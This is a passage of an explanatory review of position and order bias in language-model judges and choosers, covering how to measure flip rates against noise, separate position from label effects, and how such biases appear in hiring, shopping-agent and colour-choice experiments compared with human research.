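The test changes only the order of the options, so it isolates the effect of order. Other biases are harder to isolate. A judge may favour long answers, for instance, but researchers can't change an answer's length without changing the answer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that the data alone cannot determine how much to correct for such biases, so the correction depends on the statistician's assumptions. Position is the exception, because researchers can present the same pair in both orders.

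Suppose two models each judge 100 pairs of essays in both orders:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the same essay both times | 60 pairs | 60 pairs |
| Picks the first place both times | 30 pairs | 20 pairs |
| Picks the second place both times | 10 pairs | 20 pairs |
| **Flip rate** | 40% | 40% |
| **First-choice share** | 60% | 50% |

A model that picks the first place both times has picked a different essay each time, so the pair counts as a flip. The first-choice share covers all 200 choices. For Model 1, the 60 consistent pairs supply 60 first-place choices, because the winning essay came first once in each pair, and the 30 pairs in which it always picked the first place supply another 60. That makes 120 out of 200. If f is the share of pairs in which the model picks the first place both times, and s the share in which it picks the second place both times, then

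flip rate = f + s

first-choice share = 50% + (f − s) ÷ 2

The flip rate doesn't show which position the model favours. The first-choice share shows only the net direction, so Model 2 gets the same 50% as a model that never flips. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) notes that a model can be sensitive to order without having an overall position bias, though a model that is insensitive to order can't have one. The first-choice share is still better for comparing models with people, because researchers can calculate it even when each person sees only one order.

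Researchers often try to cancel position bias by averaging the two orders, but this also understates the preference they want to measure. If one writer's essays win 45 of Model 1's 60 consistent pairs and another writer's essays win the other 15, the first writer wins 75% of those pairs. Averaging counts each of the 40 flipped pairs as half a win for each writer, which lowers the first writer's overall share to 65%.

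This compression can be large. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. In the 27 runs that recorded positions, order decided the choice on 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time on items where its choice stayed the same after the order was swapped. The 83% figure isn't its true preference either, because it leaves out the items the model had the most trouble deciding.

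### Finding the noise level

Some choices would change between runs even if the order stayed the same. In the earlier example, a model at temperature 1 names Ana 60% of the time when her résumé comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. In a swap test, the model picks the first résumé both times with probability 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% and the second résumé both times with probability 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. The flip rate is the sum of these, 51%, which looks like a very large order effect.

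But if the researcher sends the identical prompt twice, the two answers differ 48% of the time with Ana first and 49.5% of the time with Ben first. The average of these, 48.75%, is the repeat rate. Swapping the résumés adds only 2.25 points to it. For a model whose answers are independent random draws, the relation is exact:

flip rate = repeat rate + (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing an option when it comes first and when it comes second. With many pairs, the last term is the average over all pairs. The repeat rate can't exceed 50%, so a flip rate well above 50% can't come from noise alone, though a lower flip rate might.

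Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, separately measure how consistently a judge model gives the same verdict when a prompt is repeated, how consistently it picks the same answer when the order is swapped, and how strongly it prefers one position. Repeating prompts is still necessary at temperature 0. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four models judge the summaries in pairs. They used temperature 0 where they could, and sent some of the prompts three times.

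Repeating the same prompt changed only 1.6% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 4.1% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. It changed 12.8% of verdicts from GPT-5-mini, whose temperature users can't set, and 14.9% from GPT-OSS-120b, which samples at random while it reasons. When the summaries came before the article, noise could account for well over half of GPT-OSS-120b's flip rate of about 24%, but almost none of GPT-4o-mini's 46%.

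Results can also differ between whole runs. Żatuchin found that GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time in one run of a film test and 49% of the time in another run of the same test on the same day.

The size of an order effect can also vary with the wording of the prompt. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's small Gemma 4-e4b two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. The model favoured the first document under all ten wordings tested. But moving a recommendation from second place to first multiplied the odds in its favour by about 1.4 under one wording and 5.9 under another, so a single prompt is a poor guide to the general size of a position effect.

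Fitch also swapped which word each document recommended. The documents had headings such as "Official Guideline" and "Team Update". Without this swap, a model that tends to choose the word "Agile" regardless of its source would seem to favor whichever document recommended it. Swapping only the order of the documents would not have revealed this mistake.

### Testing significance

If Model 1 had no preference for either place, each of its 40 flips would be equally likely to favour the first or the second. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then occur in about one in 450 cases, so the bias towards the first place is unlikely to be due to chance. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

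Model 2's split of 20 to 20 shows no direction, but the order may still affect its choices. To find out, a researcher has to compare its flip rate with its repeat rate. The bootstrap is one way to get a margin of error. The researcher draws 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing the same pair to be drawn more than once, recalculates both rates, and does this about a thousand times. If the flip rate exceeds the repeat rate in nearly all of these samples, the order affects the model's choices.

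The sample size for both tests is the number of pairs, not the number of calls to the model. A thousand calls on ten pairs provide a lot of information about those pairs but little about others. Żatuchin shows that the wrong unit can mislead. When each choice counted as a separate observation, models seemed to favour their own writing by 3.9 standard errors. When each combination of writer and judge counted once, a preference that large would arise by chance 14% of the time.

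With enough pairs, even a trivial bias becomes significant, so the size of the effect needs its own measure. The usual test for uneven choices among several places produces a statistic, χ² (chi-squared), that grows with the number of choices. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) corrects for this with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² ÷ (N × (n − 1)))

N is the number of choices and n is the number of places. V ranges from 0, when the model picks all places equally often, to 1, when it always picks the same one. With two options, V is twice the distance between 50% and the share of choices that go to the first place, which gives 0.2 for Model 1 and 0 for Model 2.

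Three options can be listed in 6 orders, and five options in 120. Researchers often rotate the list instead of testing every order, so that each option appears once in each place. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested how many orders are enough to detect an order effect. They studied Laya, a small model that scores all the options at once instead of writing an answer. Laya's answers to some questions changed with the order. Testing two random orders identified 77% of those questions when they had three options and 48% when they had 12.

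The flip rate depends on how many orders the researcher tries. On the same 270 questions with 12 options, Laya's flip rate was 27% with six orders and 35% with 24. Two models' flip rates are comparable only if the researcher tried the same number of orders on both.

### Separating place from label

A swap test can't distinguish a position bias from a label bias if the first option is always labeled A. Researchers can separate the two by labeling the first option B and the second A. A model biased toward the first position will still pick the first option, but a model biased toward the letter A will pick the second. Researchers can also remove the labels and have the model write out its choice.

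*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) summarises early work on multiple-choice tests by Zheng and colleagues (2024). They concluded that a preference for particular letters was the main cause of inconsistent answers, and that researchers often overestimated the effect of position.

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5 to 160 numbered options, one of them correct. The models' answers clustered near the front, and more so as the list grew. The answers still clustered there when the researchers reversed the numbering so that the first options had the highest numbers, so a preference for low numbers wasn't the cause.

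The later the correct option appeared in a long list, the less often Llama-3.1-8B chose it. With 160 options, combining its answers from several shuffled versions of the list raised its accuracy by about 20 points on two tasks. Splitting the list into small groups and then comparing the options it chose from each helped about as much, so the gain from shuffling may not come entirely from cancelling the position bias.

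A model can be biased towards both certain places in a list and certain letters. Khan and L gave Laya 12 options with identical descriptions and assigned the letters to places at random. An unbiased model would have given each place 8.3% of the probability, but Laya gave one place 18% and another 4%. It also favoured some letters. Khan and L then retrained it with a layout in which every option starts at the same position and the options can't influence one another. The preference for places almost disappeared, but about half of the preference for letters remained.

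Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, used questions made of random words, so that no answer could be right. Some models relied on an answer's position, some on its label, some on how often each answer had been correct in the worked examples, and some on a mixture. To reduce these biases, Nowak and colleagues suggest giving every option the same label and asking the model to give the whole answer.

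### When the model can call a tie

Model 1 had to name a winner every time. Suppose it could also answer "equal", and that of its 40 flipped pairs, 15 become "equal" in both orders, 15 become "equal" in one order only, and 10 still flip. If the researcher counts only the pairs that still flip, the flip rate falls from 40% to 10%, even if the model's preferences haven't changed. Also counting the pairs with "equal" in only one order would give 25%, while leaving out every pair with an "equal" would give 10 out of 70, or 14%.

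Zarei and colleagues found that letting judges answer "equal" often made them less consistent. When the article came before the summaries, adding this option lowered GPT-5-mini's flip rate from 27% to 13%. But on a further 26% of pairs, the model answered "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other, so the share of pairs affected by order rose from 27% to 39%. That share rose in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

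DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "equal", but adding that option still raised its share of first-place choices from 76% to 85%. A tie option can therefore change a model's bias as well as how researchers measure it.

When Zarei and colleagues combined the tie option with a written analysis of each summary, the share of comparisons affected by order fell by 44% to 65%. In this version, the judges compared the summaries separately on four criteria, including fluency and how much important information they kept. Part of the reduction may come from the design, since the judge wrote each analysis once and saw the same text in both orders.

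The judges also named a winner far less often. They picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons and answered "equal" both times in most of the rest. A judge that always answered "equal" would never flip, but it would be useless for identifying a winner, so a low flip rate means little without the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner in both orders.

### Why easy questions hide the bias

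Position usually has little effect on a model's choice when the model can answer the question correctly. Suppose a model is given 100 four-option questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over the four positions, and picks A whenever it can't find the answer. If it can answer 70 correctly, it picks A 47.5% of the time, and the bias is obvious. If it can answer 98, it picks A 26.5% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from 25%, even though it still picks A on every question it can't answer.

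Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested four models on five subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, with the answers in every possible order. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The strongest models score above that range on the standard test, so Tamba concludes that failing to detect bias there doesn't show that they are unbiased, because the test can't measure it.

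The upper limit follows from the arithmetic, but the lower limit may hold only for these models and subjects, because other researchers have found large biases in models with low accuracy. Tamba's warning also applies to the test by Li and colleagues described earlier, which used MMLU too. GPT-5.2's gap of 2.2 points between its best and worst positions may reflect how easy the questions were more than how the model treats order.

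### Where models stand

Judges flip most often when they compare nearly identical texts. Lech Mazur's benchmark (April 2026) has models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model flipped on 45% of the pairs for which it gave a decisive verdict, and GPT-5.4 flipped on 66%, more than noise alone can explain. On average, models picked the first story 63% of the time. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but gave decisive verdicts on only 55% of pairs.

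Mazur added that people "look less order-biased than the LLM judges" and linked to a study of survey questions with two possible answers. The two tasks differ, because people who answer a survey question often already have an opinion, while a judge of two nearly identical stories has very little basis for choosing between them.

Zarei and colleagues found that flip rates without a tie option ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The study appeared in November 2026, but its judge models date from 2024 and 2025, so it is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

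The position a judge favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary both times for 52% of pairs and the second both times for only 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. Judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. A researcher who had tried only one layout would have reported a primacy or recency bias as a fixed trait of the model.

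At the other extreme, Gemma 4 31B rarely changed its answer with the order when Khan and L had it classify short texts. It did so on 0.9% of 106 questions about sentiment, 2.4% of 82 about hardware failures and none of 58 about support tickets. These samples are small, so even with no changes in 58 questions, the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

These results probably differ mainly because the better option was easier for the model to identify in one test than in the other. Gemma's questions were clear, because another model wrote them and Khan and L kept only those that model answered the same way on a second, blind reading. Gemma got at least 96% of them right. The summaries, in contrast, covered the same articles at nearly the same length.

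Labruna and colleagues tested this explanation directly by making the same questions harder. They took 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and asked them with and without the passage that contained the answer. In a third version, both answers were irrelevant to the question. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model picked the target answer when it came first than when it came second. (In the third version, the target was one of the two irrelevant answers.)

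| Model | With the passage | Without the passage | Both answers irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2 | 15 | 35 |
| Phi-4-14B | 1 | −12 | 42 |
| Gemini 2 | 2 | −7 | −27 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 3 | −18 |

The order effect grew with each increase in difficulty for all five models, although its direction changed along the way for Phi-4, Gemini 2 and Gemma-3. Llama's bias is smaller than its 37 points suggest, because it failed to give a valid answer far more often when the correct answer came second. Labruna and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but three levels of difficulty are too few to establish that.

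Laya shows the same pattern within one set of questions. Its answer changed with the order on 54% of the questions in its least confident third, and on 8% in its most confident third. Zarei and colleagues, however, found that the pairs on which judges changed their verdict with the order were barely more similar than the pairs they judged consistently. All their pairs were so similar that there may have been little difference to detect.

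The order effect seems to depend on how hard the difference between the options is for the model to find, rather than how large it is. Roy and colleagues built résumés that differed in known qualifications, but models still often chose the weaker one. The flip rate also doesn't show whether a model had a weak preference or none, a distinction central to the study by Yin and colleagues.

### Shopping agents

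Position effects are also large when models choose among real products. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built ACES, a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. An AI agent sees a screenshot and buys one product for a customer with no particular requirements. The researchers ran 500 trials per product category, each time shuffling the products and randomly varying prices, ratings, review counts and promotional tags, so that they could estimate the effect of each position separately from everything else.

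Their statistical model gives every product a score U, the sum of the contributions from its place, its price and its other features. The probability that the agent buys product j is

e^(Uⱼ) ÷ (the sum of e^U over all eight products)

If all eight products are identical, only their places affect the result, and each would sell 12.5% of the time to an unbiased agent. The published estimates imply these shares instead:

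| Agent | Best place | Share | Worst place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three agents favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. If a product moved from the bottom row to the top, its seller could roughly double the price without losing sales to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

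Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The effects also persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so the effects don't depend on image processing. In the text list, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the first position, as GPT-4.1 did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

No people shopped in the mock shop, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents are more biased than human customers. Allouah and colleagues note that ranking affects people's purchases too, but argue that the agents' responses vary so much in size that most must differ from people's. The effects can also change between versions of a model. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top.

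## The 2025 study that reported order effects unknown in people

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin and colleagues reported three patterns in language models that they had not found in research on people. Models moved from favouring early options to favouring later ones as the options got worse, sometimes favoured the middle of three, and favoured particular names. The researchers also tried to tell whether a model that names the first of two applicants rates them equally or rates the second higher. Naming the first does little harm if the model rates them equally, but more if it rates the second higher.

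### Résumés and wall colours

The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, three small models from 2024. In one task, the model acted as a hiring manager and named the strongest of two or three candidates for a job as a mechanical engineer, registered nurse, journalist or estate agent. In the other, it chose the best colour for a child's room.

Both tasks had four tiers of quality: Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak for résumés, and Ideal, Fair, Plain and Harsh for colours. GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés in sets of four, starting with an outstanding candidate and making each one weaker than the last. Each model proposed its own colours, so the three models did not all choose among the same ones. GPT-4o-mini's Ideal pair was Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, and its Harsh pair was Onyx and Obsidian.

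The models compared options from the same tier, in every possible order, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. They had to answer with one colour or one name, so they couldn't declare a tie. Each pair of colours received 50 answers per order at each temperature. The résumés carried invented personal details, which the researchers swapped between the two résumés in each pair so that a well-liked name could not favour one of them.

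### From first to last as quality falls

The table shows how often each model picked the first of two options at temperature 1.

| Model | Task | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
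| Llama 3 8B | Colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | Résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first option in the top tier and the second in the bottom tier. With Weak résumés, none of them picked the first candidate in 192 comparisons. The models switched at different points. Claude 3 Haiku already favoured the second option in the second tier, while Llama still favoured the first of two Plain colours, though not significantly.

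The résumés are better evidence for this shift than the colours. Each model saw only one pair of colours per tier, so even p-values as small as 10⁻²⁶ are weak evidence about good or bad colours in general. GPT-4o-mini's pairs also differ in more than quality, since Onyx and Obsidian are two names for nearly the same black. The résumé test used four pairs per tier, one for each profession. But a weak résumé has fewer achievements to list and is probably shorter, so something other than quality could be causing the shift.

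### The middle of three

With three options, the models again favoured the first option in the top tier. In the lower tiers, whether they favoured the middle or the last option varied by model. Across the 24 combinations of model, task and tier at temperature 1, the last option was the most frequent choice in ten, the first in eight and the middle in six.

Four of those six come from GPT-4o-mini, which picked the middle résumé between 82% and 92% of the time in every tier but the best. Claude 3 Haiku picked the middle of three Harsh colours 69% of the time. It also picked the middle of three Good résumés 47% of the time, but that could be due to chance. Llama never favoured the middle, and at temperature 0 it split its choices among Fair colours evenly between the first and last places. Yin and colleagues call the centrality bias "a consistent preference for the middle option", which describes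 GPT-4o-mini's choices of résumés but not the results as a whole.

*SCOPE* (2025), which proposes a way to correct multiple-choice tests for position bias, also found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose middle positions relatively often when there were five options. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the first option in the same test, so its preference for the middle seems to depend on the task.

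Adding a third option can also reverse a preference that stays the same in the swap test. GPT-4o-mini chose Pale Coral over Emerald Green in both orders, but when it saw Emerald Green, Pale Coral and Beige, in that order, it consistently chose Emerald Green. This breaks a standard rule of rational choice, that adding an option should not change which of the other two ranks higher.

### Names and gender

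For the triples of résumés, the researchers used 30 common American names chosen to avoid signals of race or ethnicity. If names made no difference, a model would have picked each one 32 times. GPT-4o-mini picked each name between 26 and 38 times. Claude 3 Haiku picked Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times.

Claude 3 Haiku may have been responding to surnames as well as first names. Each surname belonged to one man and one woman. The model chose the two people called Harris least often, and both people called Clark were among the five it chose most often.

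To compare order with gender, Yin and colleagues paired men with women. They defined the favoured position in each tier as the one that won most often when both candidates had the same gender. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in that position 92.8% of the time and chose the woman 55.7% of the time. For Claude 3 Haiku the figures were 84% and about 59%. The researchers report two different figures for how often Llama chose the favoured position, 72.3% and 86.5%. The lower figure seems to come from counting the second position as favoured for Good résumés, where Llama favoured the first.

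Order clearly mattered more than gender in these comparisons, but the averages understate the effect of gender. When position decides every answer, the woman is chosen half the time, because she is in the favoured position half the time. An effect of gender can only appear when position doesn't decide every answer. Among Good résumés, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 67% of the time. It picked the first candidate in 41% of comparisons when that candidate was a woman and in 6% when it was a man. Among the Best résumés, Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women was stronger than its preference for a position.

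### A broken tie or an overturned preference

The central idea of the study is a distinction among three states that a model can be in when it compares options a and b. Let P(a) be the share of answers that go to a when both orders appear equally often. Then, in simplified form:

| State | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for a | a wins in both orders, so P(a) = 100% | Not needed |
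| Fragile preference for a | The order decides, so P(a) = 50% | P(a) is above 50% |
| Indifference | The order decides, so P(a) = 50% | P(a) = 50% |

Researchers can't distinguish fragile preferences from indifference at temperature 0, but they can at temperature 1. Yin and colleagues explain why with a made-up example. Suppose option a has a value of 5, option b has a value of 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0, the first option always wins, even though b is better. If a comes first, it wins by 5.2 to 5.1, and if b comes first, it wins by 5.3 to 5.

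Now suppose that temperature 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value, with every amount equally likely. The range is 0.8 wide.

- With a first, a wins if 5.2 + noise is at least 5.1. The noise must be −0.1 or more, which has probability 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625.
- With b first, b wins if 5.3 + noise is at least 5. The noise must be −0.3 or more, which has probability 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875.

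So b wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first, 37.5% when it comes second, and 62.5% overall. The first option still has an advantage, but the preference for b is now visible.

In the real experiment, the order decided the choice for all twelve pairs of colours at temperature 0. The models picked the same position at least 98% of the time. At temperature 1, with 600 answers per pair, eight of the twelve pairs showed a significant preference for one colour. Most of these preferences were slight, with the preferred colour winning between 54% and 65% of the time. Five of the twelve pairs of résumés also showed a significant preference, and the largest split was 66 to 34.

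There may be more hidden preferences than these counts suggest. The statistical test treated the 600 answers like tosses of a single coin, but answers vary less than that when position determines most of them, so the test can miss a real preference of a few points. If position determines every answer, each option wins half the time whatever the model prefers, as Żatuchin also points out. For example, GPT-4o-mini always picked the first of two Best résumés, so the result was 50–50, which is not evidence that the model was indifferent.

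With the colours, researchers could make the opposite mistake and take a preference for a name as a preference for a colour. The model answers with a colour's name, and it may produce some names more readily than others. Llama could favour Hot Pink over Burgundy because of the phrase, regardless of which colour suits a children's room. The résumé test controls for this, because the two names it used appeared equally often on each résumé.

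More seriously, the scheme of values and bonuses fits any result. Each pair yields two numbers, the probability of choosing option a when it comes first and when it comes second, and the scheme has two quantities to adjust, the gap in value and the size of the bonus. To show that order makes a model choose the worse option, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same choices. Roy and colleagues used résumés of known quality, so their results are more direct evidence of harm from order than anything in *Fragile Preferences*.

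### Pairs chosen to be close

From the three options in each tier, Yin and colleagues selected a pair in which neither option consistently beat the other. This was reasonable, since order effects are easiest to study when the options are close. But it excluded pairs that a model decides on content, so it is unsurprising that order determined the choice in all twelve pairs of colours. The study can't show how often order would determine the choice between two ordinary applicants.

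The way the researchers selected pairs does not explain the shift from first to last. A pair can flip because the model always picks the first option or because it always picks the second, and the researchers accepted both kinds. Nothing in the procedure would make good pairs flip one way and poor pairs the other.

Order effects can look very different when options are paired at random. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five newer models choose between two first names, two numbers or two fictional cities, using 50 wordings of the question at temperature 1. Four of the models picked the name listed first between 51% and 57% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 picked it 82% of the time. With cities, GPT-5 Mini favoured the second option, picking the first 39% of the time. Models also tended to pick the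 first option more often when the question was phrased as an instruction.

The same experiment supports the finding that models prefer some names to others. All five models favoured names popular among babies born in 2020, and most of them also favoured names that begin with a vowel. However, Blumer and colleagues asked the models which name they preferred, not whom they would hire.

### How much a wrong choice can cost

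In the example with values of 5 and 5.1, order can overturn the preference only because the gap of 0.1 is smaller than the bonus of 0.2. If b had a value of 5.3, it would win from either position at temperature 0. When order does overturn a preference, the chosen option is therefore never worse than the other by more than the bonus. This fits the pattern in models that act as judges. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), their position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality.

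Yin and colleagues write that order can lead to the selection of "significantly inferior options", which sounds worse than what they measured. A split of 66 to 34 over 600 answers leaves almost no doubt about which résumé the model prefers, but it doesn't show that the preferred résumé is much better. The researchers had chosen two résumés that were close in quality.

The limit on the loss is reassuring only if the bonus is small. In two of the models Roy and colleagues tested, the bonus for coming second was large enough to outweigh differences such as a software engineer's experience with SQL. The loss is also measured by the model's assessment of value, and an employer may care a great deal about a difference that barely affects that assessment.

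### Newer models

The only larger model in *Fragile Preferences* is Claude 4 Sonnet, which Yin and colleagues tested on pairs of colours. It picked the first option 91% of the time in the Ideal tier, then 16%, 4% and 2% in the tiers below. So the shift also occurs in a larger model, and it was steeper than in Claude 3 Haiku. But the reported test again used only one pair per tier and did not include résumés or triples.

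Later work on résumés doesn't clearly confirm or refute the shift. Roy and colleagues also gave their four models lists of four résumés in all 24 orders. The models chose the strongest résumé most often when it came last and less often the nearer it was to the top, so the middle had no special advantage. Late positions did best even when the résumé variants had all the required qualifications and some extra ones. This may not contradict a preference for the first of two good options, because two of the three models that Yin and colleagues tested favoured the first résumé only when both candidates were outstanding, and a candidate who merely suits the job may not reach that level.

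The effect can also be small. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models rank sets of four applications of varying quality, with ties allowed, in hiring, lending and medical triage. Coming first improved an application's rank by only about a tenth of a place, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender on the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. Order again appears at least as important as demographics, but both effects are tiny, and the difference between them is within the margin of error.

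When the four applications were identical apart from a name or an irrelevant detail, these models judged them tied every time. Yin and colleagues did not allow ties, and their results might have looked different if they had. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates and let them decline to choose. For software engineers, GPT-5 declined 98% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%, and Llama 3.1 8B declined only 18%. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in *Fragile Preferences*, declined 72% of the time for software engineers and 46% for nurse practitioners.

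When GPT-4o-mini failed to pick the stronger candidate, it also declined to choose in 93% of cases rather than picking the weaker one. Many of the choices that order decided in the earlier study may therefore be ones the model would have declined to make. Castleman and colleagues put the résumés in random order and did not compare the two orders, so their results can't show how much of the order effect would remain.

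### Sampling at a higher temperature

Yin and colleagues propose querying a model several times at a higher temperature and counting the answers. This goes against the common advice to use a low temperature when accuracy matters. In the made-up example, a single answer picks the better option half the time at temperature 0 if the order is random, and 62.5% of the time at temperature 1.

The remedy works only if the user also varies the order. If option a always comes first, the model picks it in 62.5% of its answers at temperature 1, even though b is better. A majority vote over a hundred answers would then almost always pick the worse option.

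A higher temperature also makes the model's choices less reliable when its preference is robust. If b has a value of 5.3, the model always picks it at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the model still picks b every time b comes first, but only 62.5% of the time when b comes second, or 81% overall. A user would do better to ask once in each order at temperature 0, and to sample at temperature 1 only if the two answers disagree.

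Finding a model's overall preference by sampling can take many calls. GPT-4o-mini chose Gentle Coral over Buttercream Yellow 56% of the time across both orders. The published figures imply that it chose Gentle Coral about 95% of the time when that colour came first and 17% when it came second. A majority vote would need about 70 calls, half in each order, to pick Gentle Coral 95% of the time. If the provider reveals the probabilities of the possible answers, two calls, one in each order, are enough, because sampling only estimates those probabilities.

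Researchers learn very little from sampling some models repeatedly. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) designed hiring prompts that should have given a candidate an even chance, but GPT-4's probabilities were often close to 0 or 1. Two of the services Vohra and Ravikiran used also added randomness that the researchers could not control.

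Having the model score each résumé separately also avoids the problem, because there is no order to vary. Roy and colleagues found that scores from 0 to 100 responded to changes in qualifications more reliably than pass-or-fail decisions or ratings from 1 to 5. MiniMax-M3, for example, gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones. When it could answer only yes or no, it shortlisted all three versions every time.

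Yin and colleagues also suggest using the bias as a signal, since a strong preference for the first option may mean that both options are good. That would require separate calibration for each model and task, because a preference for the second of two résumés could mean that both are Good with GPT-4o-mini but at best Mediocre with Llama.

### The claim about people

*Fragile Preferences* did not have people choose colours or candidates. Yin and colleagues call the shift with quality and the centrality bias unique to language models based on their reading of earlier research, which is the weakest of the four standards for a distinct bias. They acknowledge this in the body of the paper by writing that nobody has reported these effects "to our knowledge", but the abstract refers without qualification to "distinct failure modes not seen in human decision-making".

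They also suggest that the new patterns have different causes in models, but did not test any cause. Drawing on research on human decisions, they tentatively propose that a model compares each option with a reference point from its training data. They add that this doesn't readily explain the preference for the middle.

Comparing models with people can be easy. Vitali and Banaji had ratings from about 600 people for the same kinds of scenario that their models rated. Whether the man or the woman came first changed the ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had no detectable effect on people's ratings. The colour task would be just as easy to give to people, because it is one short question.

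## Checking the claims of novelty against human research

Yin and colleagues knew of no research showing the shift with quality or the preference for the middle in people. They also knew of none that found a preference for particular names "under comparable conditions". One earlier study would refute a claim of novelty, but a search can easily miss it because psychologists use several terms for these effects. They have written about the shift as the "time-order error" and the "word-order effect", and about the preference for the middle as the "centre-stage effect" and "edge aversion".

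### The shift with quality

Englund and Hellström (2013), in *Beware how you compare*, describe an experiment from the year before that found the same shift in people. They printed the names of two everyday things on the left and right of a page, such as "apple" and "pear" or "headache" and "stomach ache". Participants marked a statement such as "apple I like more than pear" and also rated how much they liked each thing. They tended to prefer the thing on the left, which they read first, when both were attractive, and the one on the right when both were unattractive. The effect varied linearly with how much people liked the pair.

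A paper published 13 years earlier had already reported, in people, the pattern that the three models showed. The claim that no human study reports the shift is therefore wrong in its general form.

#### How one weight produces both halves

Englund and Hellström describe the effect with the sensation-weighting model, which Hellström had developed in 1979 for comparisons of loudness. In this model, people don't simply subtract one option's value from the other's. They mix each value with a reference level, a neutral point that depends on their surroundings and earlier experience, and the mixture can differ between the two options:

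d = k × {[s₁ψ₁ + (1 − s₁)ψᵣ] − [s₂ψ₂ + (1 − s₂)ψᵣ]} + b

Here d is the strength of the preference for the first option, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the values of the two options, and ψᵣ is the reference level. The weights s₁ and s₂ control how much of each option's own value enters the comparison, k sets the scale, and b is a constant bias towards one position. If both options have the same value ψ and there is no constant bias, the formula reduces to

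d = k(s₁ − s₂)(ψ − ψᵣ)

Suppose the first option has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.6, the reference level is 0, and k is 1.

| Pair | First option counts as | Second option counts as | Difference | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good options, each worth 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | First |
| Two neutral options, each worth 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Two bad options, each worth −2 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.4 | Second |

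The heavier weight makes a good first option's merits count more and a bad first option's faults count more. A simple bonus for coming first would favour the first option in every row, so it could not produce both effects.

Yin and colleagues suggest a similar reference point for models, drawn from training data. They add that a model inflates options above this point and penalises options below it. But if the model inflates two good options equally, neither gains an advantage. The account is therefore incomplete without a reason why the model exaggerates the first option's value more than the second's, such as unequal weights.

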